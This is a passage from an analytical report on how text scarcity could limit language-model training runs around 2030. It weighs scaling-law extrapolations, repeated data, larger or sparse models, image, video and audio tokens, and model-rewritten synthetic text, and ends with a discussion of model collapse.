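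All these figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it. The largest model in those runs had about 16 billion parameters, so the 167-trillion-parameter model in the table is about 10,000 times larger. The constants are also uncertain. The estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the loss above E in the table, although E cancels out in a comparison of two runs.

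The low ratios of tokens to parameters are also a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula matched them poorly, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some large models in that part of the data had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute. The last row of the table, with 0.6 tokens per parameter, is close to this region.

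Newer experiments suggest that the formula is too optimistic about large models with little text. Because it adds the size and data terms separately, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would predict. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

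L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the original formula. On the largest held-out runs, the new version reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent in one dataset, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent in another.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same interaction in smaller runs that repeated data. Larger models gained more from having 400 million unique tokens instead of 100 million. A large model therefore loses more from a shortage of text than the table implies, though nobody has measured how much more at 1e29 FLOP.

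### Effective parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues allowed for oversized models in their 2023 formula by discounting the extra parameters, much as they discounted repeated tokens:

effective parameters = N₀(1 + S*(1 − e^(−S/S*)))

N₀ is the compute-optimal number of parameters for the unique tokens available. S is the number of parameters beyond N₀, divided by N₀, so a model three times as large as N₀ has an S of 2. S* is a constant, estimated at 5.3. The formula replaces N with the number of effective parameters, which equals the actual number for models smaller than N₀ and approaches a limit of 6.3 times N₀ as a model grows.

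With the discount, a shortage of text wastes much more compute. For 100 trillion tokens, N₀ is 6.8 trillion, so the 167-trillion-parameter model in the table has only about 42 trillion effective parameters. It would perform only as well as an optimal run using 81 per cent less compute, compared with 57 per cent less without the discount. With 300 trillion tokens, the discount would raise the loss from 7 to 14 per cent.

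Lovelace and colleagues give good reason to doubt the discount, which had mostly been correcting for a poor starting formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the formula's constants for model size and data from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation among their own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those single-epoch runs explained 99 per cent and raised the estimate of S* from 5.3 to 3,294, which makes the discount negligible for any plausible model.

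### When models outgrow their data

Small experiments show that adding parameters can make a model worse. Xu and colleagues trained models for one pass over 100 million tokens, and the loss rose from 4.87 for a model with 72 million parameters to 5.30 for one with 1.4 billion. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, since the models processed each passage only once. At the batch size used, one pass takes about 380 steps, which may be too few to train a large model well.

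Overfitting becomes the main danger once the model makes several passes over the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how a developer with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute should train a model. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the best number of epochs for each model, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

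Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. The largest models needed a value of 3.2, about 30 times the usual one, and eight epochs. The loss then kept falling as models grew, and followed the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75. Kim and colleagues expressed the gain as data efficiency, meaning how many times more unique text the usual method would need for the same loss. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 2.09 times as data-efficient. For an infinitely large model, the formula gives 2.29 times.

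An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, worked better still. Each model starts from different random parameters and processes the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the usual method. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 times is for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models.

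An ensemble takes more compute to run because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new model trains on text that the ensemble generates. They distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into one model of that size, which kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

Masking some of the input can also help. Xu and colleagues started with models that already used strong weight decay. In each training step, the model predicted the next tokens of a passage twice, once from the intact text and once with a random share of the earlier tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every size, by 0.006 for the 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It requires an extra forward pass on every batch.

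The effect on actual tasks is less clear. The largest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither model did the task well.

The same experiments explain part of the apparent advantage of diffusion models when text is scarce. With the usual weight decay, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, and an autoregressive one reached 3.88. Stronger weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two models are about equal, and most of the earlier gap came from training the autoregressive model with too little weight decay.

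Getting all these gains in a 2030-scale run would take too much compute. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1,100 times as much compute as a run on 200 million tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, and the ensemble used at least five times more than that. For 100 trillion tokens, 1,100 times the Chinchilla budget is 3.3e30 FLOP, which is above even the high hardware limit. A run of 1e29 FLOP has only about 33 times the Chinchilla budget. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 100 trillion is more than 60,000 times as many.

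The methods are more practical for subjects with little text. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help here.

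### A larger model or more epochs

Developers can combine a larger model with repeated data. For a fixed amount of compute, the increase in model size multiplied by the number of epochs equals the ratio of the text needed at the optimal model size to the unique text available. With 100 trillion unique tokens, that ratio is 4.75 for a run of 1e29 FLOP. The developer could make the model 4.75 times larger and train for one epoch, keep the optimal size and train for 4.75 epochs, or make the model about 2.2 times larger and train for about 2.2 epochs.

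Lovelace and colleagues tested this choice with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. They trained the model that each of three formulas recommended:

| Basis of the recommendation | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens count as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' formula | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

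The largest model was best, and it also did best on average across 19 language tasks. Lovelace and colleagues' formula favours still larger models and fewer epochs as compute increases. Chai and Xiong instead found that, for a fixed set of unique tokens, the best model size and number of epochs both grow roughly with the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving.

Both results favour some repetition of the data over only enlarging the model. Under the cautious multiplier for repetition, two epochs of 100 trillion tokens are worth 200 trillion fresh ones. A run of 1e29 FLOP could then train 83 trillion parameters and match an optimal run of 7.7e28 FLOP. With four epochs at the middle multiplier, the same compute could train 42 trillion parameters and match an optimal run of 8.6e28 FLOP. With one epoch, it could train 167 trillion parameters but would match an optimal run of only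 4.3e28 FLOP. Extra parameters are therefore most useful for making up any data shortage that remains after a few epochs.

### Sparse models when text is scarce

Sparse mixture-of-experts models use more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, so a shortage of text affects them more. Nesov argues that the shortage should push developers towards more active parameters and less sparsity. For a fixed compute budget, models with fewer active parameters have to repeat scarce text more often, which raises their loss.

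The shift is larger for sparser models because they train best on more tokens. At 1e20 FLOP, Abnar and colleagues' results imply that the best dense model needs about 25 billion tokens and the best model with 98 per cent of its experts inactive needs about 63 billion. With only 2 billion unique tokens, these runs would take about 13 and 32 epochs. Nesov suggests that a model with 90 to 95 per cent of its experts inactive might then beat one with 98 per cent inactive, and would still beat a dense model.

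Nesov inferred this from experiments with plentiful text, but a direct test supports much of it. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters, between 80 million and 1 billion, on the same number of tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. Sparse models had a lower loss than dense ones for up to 16 epochs, but a higher loss at 32. Among the smallest models, the damage from repetition was clear at four epochs for sparse models and at eight for dense ones.

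The damage from repetition depended on total parameters. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it harmed sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, each with only 80 million active. Inactive experts therefore seem to add capacity for memorising text.

The router may make this worse. Jha and colleagues found that its assignment of tokens to experts settled early in training, so each expert trained on the same small part of the text in every epoch. Removing a single expert from a 128-expert model did 2.3 times as much damage when the model had trained for 32 epochs instead of one, which suggests that the experts had become more specialised. Dropout reduced both specialisation and overfitting without making the routing much less stable, so Jha and colleagues suspect that what each expert learns matters more than the routing itself.

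With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 epochs. But strong dropout raised the loss when there was little repetition, and no method did as well as training on fresh text. Weight decay made almost no difference in these experiments, though Jha and colleagues tested values only up to 0.4, far below the 3.2 that Kim and colleagues used.

A very sparse 2030-scale run could lose its advantage over a dense one. At 240 tokens per active parameter, 1e29 FLOP calls for processing 2,000 trillion tokens, or 20 epochs of 100 trillion unique tokens. That is between the 16 epochs at which sparse models still outperformed dense ones and the 32 at which they did worse. A developer could avoid this by choosing a less sparse design, or by making the model about 4.5 times larger and training for 4.5 epochs, at which point a sparse model would probably keep most of its lead.

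### The cost of a larger model

A larger model needs more memory. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes one byte, so storing the 167-trillion-parameter model would take 167 terabytes, the memory of about 2,100 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The compute-optimal model, with 35 trillion parameters, would fit on about 440. Training takes several times more memory, because the hardware also has to store the information used to adjust each parameter.

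The larger model is also slower and more expensive to use. With 167 trillion parameters, it takes nearly five times as much compute per token as the optimal model, and the chips must read more parameters from memory for every token they generate. Processing 1,000 trillion tokens for users would take 3.3e29 FLOP, over three times as much as training.

If text were plentiful, a developer could reach the same loss by training a 23-trillion-parameter model on about 317 trillion tokens. Training and using that model would take a total of 8.9e28 FLOP, compared with 4.3e29 for the larger model. The shortage of text would therefore multiply total compute by nearly five, and training compute alone by 2.3. Distillation could reduce the compute needed for use, but the large model would first have to generate the text for training the smaller one.

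Sparse designs reduce compute per token but need even more memory. At 1:32 sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, a model trained with 1e29 FLOP would have about 8 trillion active parameters and roughly 270 trillion in total. Making the model 4.5 times larger so that it needs less training text would bring the total to about 1,200 trillion parameters, enough to fill the memory of 15,000 H100s.

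## Images, video and audio as extra training data

Developers can stretch a fixed supply of text by repeating it and training larger models, but they can also train on other kinds of data. The internet holds enormous numbers of photographs, videos and recordings, and leading models already learn from them. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens to the supply. How much this would ease a shortage of text depends on what a model learns from those tokens.

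### How images, video and sound become tokens

Developers turn an image into tokens by cutting it into small squares called patches. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a setup that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid, with each patch becoming one token. Some models take in each patch as a list of numbers. Others first replace it with a code from a fixed list, which lets them predict image tokens the same way as text tokens.

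*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats video as one image per second, at 256 tokens per image. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 tokens per second for audio.

These rates are design choices and vary enormously. *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, a page on a commentator's website, quotes Nvidia's count of 9,000 trillion tokens for 20 million hours of video. That is 125,000 tokens per second of video, nearly 500 times the rate Tong and colleagues used. The page's own estimate, which assumes high-definition video at 30 frames per second, gives almost the same total.

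### Epoch AI's 400 trillion tokens

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video. YouTube has about 14 billion videos with an average length of ten minutes, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total, which Epoch AI rounded up to cover the whole internet. It also estimated that there are about 10 trillion images, based on the roughly 1 trillion photographs people take each year.

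Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per image comes from a tokenizer that represents a small image with 32 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 codes. Picking one of 2,048 codes takes 11 bits, and picking one of the 65,536 tokens in a typical text vocabulary takes 16, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used the same rate for a second of video, so a combined 20 trillion images and seconds of video give 440 trillion tokens.

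Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate a video or transcript. At up to 100 tokens per second, that comes to 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI concluded that images and video might each contribute as much data as text, which would allow a training run ten times larger. But by its central figures, adding 440 trillion non-text tokens to the 500 trillion tokens of text would make the largest compute-optimal run only 3.5 times larger.

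The result also depends heavily on the tokenizer. Here is the same stock of images and video at other rates, with the run it would support at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Tokens per image or second of video | Basis | Total tokens | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 40 trillion | 5e26 FLOP |
| 22 | Epoch AI's central rate | 440 trillion | 6e28 FLOP |
| 100 | Epoch AI's example of a high case | 2,000 trillion | 1e30 FLOP |
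| 1,024 | Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta | 20,480 trillion | 1e32 FLOP |

Going from 22 to 100 tokens multiplies the total by almost 5. Using 1,024 multiplies it by nearly 50 and makes the largest run more than 2,000 times bigger. The photographs and videos are the same in each case, so a token count alone doesn't show what the data are worth.

Epoch AI tried to compare the amount of information in each medium and got a range of 2 to 290 tokens, which it called extremely rough. Even a perfect measure of information would include detail that does almost nothing to help a model write or reason, such as the position of every leaf in a photograph of a tree.

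### Transcribing speech

Images, video and audio could relieve a shortage of text in two ways. Developers can transcribe speech into new text, and training on images or sound may also improve a model's language and reasoning, an effect called transfer. Developers can also use this data to teach a model to interpret or generate images and sound, which is valuable but doesn't relieve the shortage.

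Transcribing speech is the most dependable of these methods, but it yields fairly little text. Epoch AI assumed 3 tokens per second of speech and estimated that 30 million ten-minute podcasts would produce 2.7 billion tokens, but the correct total at that rate is 54 billion. One index lists 143 million podcast episodes with about 350 billion seconds of audio, or roughly 1 trillion tokens at the same rate.

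Video offers more text, up to 30 trillion tokens of transcripts if someone spoke in every one of the 10 trillion seconds. But much of that video contains music, silence or idle chatter. If a fifth is usable, the same share as in the middle estimate for web text, developers would get about 6 trillion tokens, less than a third of the text in all published books combined.

### Whether images improve language

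Transfer would have to supply most of any larger gain. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, come closest to measuring an exchange rate. They trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on plain text combined with either captioned images or web documents that mix text and pictures. In the formula they fitted for the loss on plain text, a token from a mixed document counts as 0.77 of a text token and a token from a captioned image as 0.44. These tokens include the words in the captions and documents, so the rates overstate what the pictures contribute.

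The formula also includes a penalty for competition between text and images, which raises the text loss as the share of image data grows. In one experiment, captioned images made up 45 per cent of the tokens used to train a 300-million-parameter model, and the text loss was 3.41. The formula reproduces that loss and gives 3.38 for a model trained on the same text without the images. The captioned images therefore made the text loss slightly worse overall.

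The constants imply a small net gain from mixed documents in the same proportion, worth about 0.2 text tokens for each token added. That gain would disappear in a much longer run, because extra tokens become less valuable while the penalty stays about the same. The penalty didn't shrink in larger models either. Liew and colleagues caution that their constants depend on the data and the tokenizer, so a forecast for 2030 can't rely heavily on them.

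The images themselves probably do not cause the harm. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding in their place. Everything else was identical, including the captions. Across six sizes, with up to 3 billion active parameters, the loss on plain text never differed by more than 0.13 per cent between the two models in a pair, and the average difference was close to zero. Their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also similar.

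Tong and colleagues reached a compatible result with more data. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of images or video. Adding video without captions very slightly improved predictions of web text, while adding captioned images made them slightly worse. Every mixture did a little worse than text alone on a second collection of text that was less like the training data. Tong and colleagues suspect that most of the harm comes from the wording of captions, which differs from ordinary prose.

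This result is reassuring for a developer who wants to add vision to a language model, but disappointing for one who has run out of text. Another 520 billion tokens of fresh text would have cut the data term of the loss by 22 per cent under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, while the same amount of video had almost no effect.

Other experiments found that different types of data can compete with each other. Khandelwal and colleagues ran 268 experiments on sparse models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters. Text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered strongly with audio, but audio had a negligible effect on the other two. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered language scores. The paper again attributes this to the unusual text in image datasets.

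Transfer works much better in the other direction, from text to visual tasks. When the same team kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, results improved on every group of visual tests. A shortage of text could therefore limit a model's visual abilities as well as its language abilities.

### Gains in reasoning

Average loss can hide improvements in particular skills. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on spatial problems described only in words, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The largest model scored 44.3 per cent overall when trained with real images and 39.9 per cent when trained with padding. On the block-stacking problems, the scores were 27.6 and 21.0 per cent. The overall advantage was only about 1.2 points at the next two sizes down, and one of the six sizes showed no advantage, so it isn't clear how the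 effect changes with scale.

The most favourable evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*. They continued training four existing models on scientific papers. One version of each model trained on text extracted from the PDFs, and another trained on pictures of the pages, learning to predict a numerical description of the next patch of the page. They then fine-tuned all versions in the same way.

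The versions trained on page images did better in all 16 comparisons on text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 47.1 per cent rather than 43.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The page images took about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the extracted text. But half the differences were smaller than one percentage point, and the advantage disappeared on test material that was mostly text.

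Zhang and colleagues show that converting diagrams and equations to plain text loses useful information. Their method gets more out of documents that developers already have, but it doesn't supply new ones. The world's academic articles contain only about 1 trillion tokens, so even doubling their value would add little to a run that needs hundreds of trillions. The results are also weak evidence about the value of ordinary video, which rarely contains the figures and formulas that made page images useful.

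### Using compute without gaining much language ability

There could easily be enough images and video to use all the compute of a 2030-scale run. Tong and colleagues argue that high-quality text is running out while visual data is endless, and they found that vision needs more data than language as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models trained on images and text from the start improve with compute at almost the same rate as GPT-3. A tenfold increase in compute lowers their loss by about 11 per cent. That loss is an average over plain text, captions and mixed documents, so the result shows that multimodal training scales well, but not that the images improve text predictions.

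The opposing view is that the extra compute would do little to improve the abilities developers most want. Epoch AI itself noted that multimodal data may be of limited use for reasoning. A run of 1e29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would process 577 trillion tokens. If 440 trillion of them came from images and video, only 137 trillion would be text, and less than a quarter of the compute would go to text. If training on images and video did not improve the model's language ability, that ability would be roughly that of a 29-trillion-parameter model trained on 137 trillion tokens, which is too little text for a model that large.

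Much of this disagreement is about which abilities matter. Video is valuable training data for a robot, a voice assistant or a program that operates a computer by looking at the screen, and developers may spend heavily on all of these. A developer who mainly wants better code, mathematics and writing has much less reason to train on video. The experiments favour the sceptical position on language, but the largest of them used only about 1 trillion tokens. A model hundreds of times larger might learn things from video that small ones don't.

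Repeating the data would not help much either. Khandelwal and colleagues found negligible benefits beyond two passes over images or audio. Five passes over 5 billion tokens gave worse results than one pass over roughly 15 billion. Epoch AI's example high case assumed ten passes over all the data, which now looks much too high for images and video.

### Low, middle and high multimodal supply

These figures give the amount of unique text that would help language and reasoning as much as the available images, video and audio:

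| Supply | Text-equivalent tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 trillion | Transcripts of public podcasts, with no transfer |
| Middle | 10 trillion | Transcripts of a fifth of public video, plus about 4 trillion for transfer |
| High | 200 trillion | Two fifths of images and video at 22 tokens each, with every token as useful as text, plus transcripts |

The middle figure's allowance for transfer is a guess. It includes a fifth of the 440 trillion visual tokens and counts each as a twentieth of a text token, because visual data had almost no measured effect on text loss but did improve spatial and scientific reasoning. Adding the middle figure to 100 trillion tokens of text would raise the largest compute-optimal run by about a fifth. The high figure would triple the supply and allow a run nine times larger, close to the tenfold increase that Epoch AI suggested, but no published experiment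 has shown that visual tokens are worth that much for language in general.

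## What text generated by models adds to training

Images, video and audio would probably add little to the supply of useful text, but models can also write text, a form of synthetic data. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects synthetic and multimodal data together to make it possible to overcome the data shortage. How much synthetic data adds depends on where its information comes from. A rewritten page may help a model learn more from the original, but its facts can come only from that page or the model that rewrote it.

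### How developers make synthetic text

By 2025 rewriting existing pages had become the dominant method, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how Nvidia rewrote English pages from Common Crawl:

1. Classifiers score each page for quality.
2. A program cuts the pages into passages of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, because the rewriting model leaves out details when passages are longer.
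3. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrites low-quality passages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. It turns high-quality passages into Wikipedia-style text, questions with answers, condensed versions, extracts and lists of facts.
4. A filter drops incomplete or very short results and strips stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version".

Su and colleagues used five prompts to rewrite each high-quality passage, which turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. Almost all the information in a rewrite comes from the source page. The rewriting model adds some knowledge when it corrects an error or selects the important points, but it can also introduce mistakes. Su and colleagues did not check their rewrites for accuracy. *Kimi K2* (2025), a paper on a sparse model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an added step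 that compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original.

Developers can also ask a model to write entirely new text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) picked random keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters about them, with definitions, examples and exercises. The keywords only set the topic, so the facts come from what the model learned in training. Any errors and gaps in its knowledge carry over to the new text.

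A different approach works for problems whose answers a program can check. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem or a programming task. The program compares each final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, and the developer trains only on solutions that pass. Moonshot AI used a similar approach after pretraining to produce examples of a model using software tools.

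When a checker accepts or rejects a model's attempts at a problem, it adds information that the model did not have. If a share p of the attempts passes, each accepted solution carries log₂(1/p) bits of this information. That is 4 bits when one attempt in 16 passes, and zero when they all pass. A few bits per solution is very little, but developers can collect more by running more attempts on more problems.

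### Rewriting compared with repetition

The most relevant experiments compare rewriting a text with training on it again. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One training mix included eight copies of the high-quality web pages, and another replaced four copies with synthetic text. The replacement raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.8 to 56.7 per cent. In a separate pair of runs, rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 per cent, but the score on MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model introduced some false information.

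Rewriting helps more with recalling facts. Moonshot AI continued training an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

A single rewrite gave 70 per cent of the improvement from ten rewrites. Moonshot AI rewrote each of its other large collections of factual text at most twice.

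In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much fresh text rewrites can replace, which benchmark scores don't show. They used the same setting as their 2025 work on unlimited compute, training 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each page up to 32 times. Without rewrites, the best loss on ordinary web text was 3.55, even with repetition and strong weight decay. With 32 rewrites per page, it was 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much original text.

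Two other arrangements worked better. One joined all the rewrites of a page into a single long document that ended with the original. The other split the page into pieces and inserted a short explanation before each new piece of how it followed from the text so far. The average lengths of the rewrites and explanations show how much each generated token was worth:

| Method | Tokens generated | Multiplier on original text | Fresh tokens replaced by one generated token |
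|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 3.7 billion | 1.48 | 0.026 |
| Joined rewrites | 3.7 billion | 1.64 | 0.034 |
| Inserted explanations | 2.2 billion | 1.80 | 0.072 |

A token in a separate rewrite was therefore worth about a fortieth of a fresh token on average. The first rewrites of a page helped more than later ones, since the improvement had almost stopped by the 32nd. The gains from joined rewrites and inserted explanations showed less sign of levelling off.

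### Large speed-ups and weak baselines

Some of the best-known results look much stronger. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. BeyondWeb's 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

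Neither figure measures how far synthetic text can stretch a limited supply of good text. Kang and colleagues compared their mixes with unfiltered Common Crawl, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which ordinary filtering also does. DatologyAI rewrote carefully selected pages and compared the result with a barely curated dataset. Its speed-up over Nvidia's synthetic text was 2.7 times. DatologyAI was also evaluating its own product, and its figures leave out the compute needed to write the text.

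BeyondWeb tested synthetic text with limited data and found that having a model write continuations of existing web pages was only slightly better than repeating the pages. The gains were much larger when the new text supplied styles that are rare on the web, such as conversation, which makes up only 2.7 per cent of web text. But the benefit of adding more conversation soon levelled off.

### The best share of synthetic text

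When ordinary text is plentiful, the best training mix contains a minority of text rewritten by models. Kang and colleagues tried ten shares of rewritten text between 0 and 100 per cent, and the best share settled at around 30 per cent. If each rewritten token is as useful as an original one, adding that share is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much original text.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that the best share grows with compute. They extended the usual loss formula to

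L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(q) + F

where q is the share of rewrites and D counts original and rewritten tokens alike. F is a penalty for repeating original text, based on the one that Lovelace and colleagues proposed. E(q) replaces the constant E and contains two opposing effects. One part rises with q because the training text becomes less like natural text, and the other falls because rewrites supply useful styles that are rare in the original text. The best share balances these effects against the compute needed to write the text.

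For predicting a broad range of text, the estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent at 3e18 FLOP to 32 per cent at 1e22 FLOP, where it levelled off. Roberts and colleagues then trained four models with 1e22 FLOP each, and the one with 32 per cent rewrites had the lowest loss. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100 per cent with much less compute, probably because the original text was educational web pages that contained little mathematics or code.

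The best mix of original and generated text changes when original text is scarce. With only 200 million original tokens, Kim and colleagues drew about 75 per cent of each batch from a stream containing both separate rewrites and copies of the original pages, or 90 per cent when they joined the rewrites. They also made 16 to 32 passes over the original text. The 30 per cent figure is therefore not a hard limit for a developer who has run out of fresh text, though a 2030-scale run is unlikely to have enough compute for so many passes.

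### Whether the gains come from a stronger generator

In most of these experiments, the model that generated the text was larger or better trained than the model that learned from it. The second model may have been acquiring capabilities the first already had, in which case the gains would be smaller for a developer training the most capable model in the world.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In Roberts and colleagues' 1e22 FLOP runs, the rewriting model had been trained with about 11 times as much compute as the models trained on its text. Rewrites lowered the average loss by 7 per cent, but a third of that reduction came from better predictions of computer code, which the rewriting model had been trained on extensively. Rewrites barely changed the loss on the web pages in C4.

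The generator's knowledge does not seem to be the main source of the gains, because larger generators do not consistently produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. BeyondWeb reports only marginal gains from using generators larger than 3 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that text from the same generator helped more when the model being trained was five times larger.

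Roberts and colleagues tested the concern more directly by not using an outside model to generate text. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mix of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best one trained on the originals alone. At 3 billion parameters, training on the originals alone gave worse results after three passes, so repeating them more was not an alternative.

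Training on rewritten versions of a text can help because a model never learns everything the original contains. Restating a fact as an answer or a table gives the model another way to learn it, and makes it harder to lower the loss by memorising the original wording. This is encouraging for leading developers, but processing data cannot create new information about its source, a basic rule of information theory, so this kind of rewriting can only recover information that was already in the text.

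### Textbooks and mathematical problems

Textbooks written from keywords did worse than rewrites. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. A mix with one third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but the advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. BeyondWeb found that summarising web pages could match Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. If summaries work as well, the benefit of the textbooks probably comes more from their concise style than from new knowledge.

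Gains from synthetic data also level off in mathematics. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method for turning existing pretraining text into varied synthetic datasets and tests it on mathematical problems. Performance improved little after about 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion. If this pattern continues, larger models will stop benefiting from a synthetic dataset after fewer tokens.

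### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models may get steadily worse. Kang and colleagues trace the term "model collapse" to Shumailov and colleagues, who described in 2023 what happens when each generation of models learns from text written by the one before. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so unusual words, facts and styles gradually disappear. Errors also accumulate, because each generation learns the mistakes of the last and adds its own.

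The usual reply is that model collapse happens when synthetic text replaces human text, whereas developers add it to human text. To see why the difference matters, suppose a researcher estimates an average from 1,000 measurements, discards them, draws 1,000 new values at random around the estimate, and averages those. Each round adds a new random error, so after 100 rounds the variance of the total error is about 100 times what it was at the start.

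Now suppose the researcher keeps the original measurements and every later set of values, and averages them all. In round k, the new values make up 1/k of the total, so their error affects the average only 1/k as much as before. After many rounds, the variance approaches (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) times its starting value, or about 1.64 times. Keeping the original data prevents a collapse, but the estimate is still worse than it was without the generated values. Unselected output from a model is therefore not worth adding unless it puts the data in a useful new form or a checker filters it.

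Other researchers doubt that mixing is enough. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found signs of collapse when as little as 1 per cent of the training data was synthetic. That experiment used a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories. In much larger experiments, Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten pages. They also found that mixing any kind of synthetic text with web pages worked better than using the synthetic text alone. But their results with synthetic textbooks resembled the predictions of collapse, particularly in short runs.

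These experiments covered only one generation. By 2030 the models that write training text will have learned from synthetic text, and some pages in new crawls that look human-written will be machine-written. Model collapse still looks avoidable for a large developer, because archives of older human text will remain available. The risk of collapse is a stronger objection to replacing most of that text than to adding a moderate number of rewrites.

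### A multiplier on existing text or an open-ended supply

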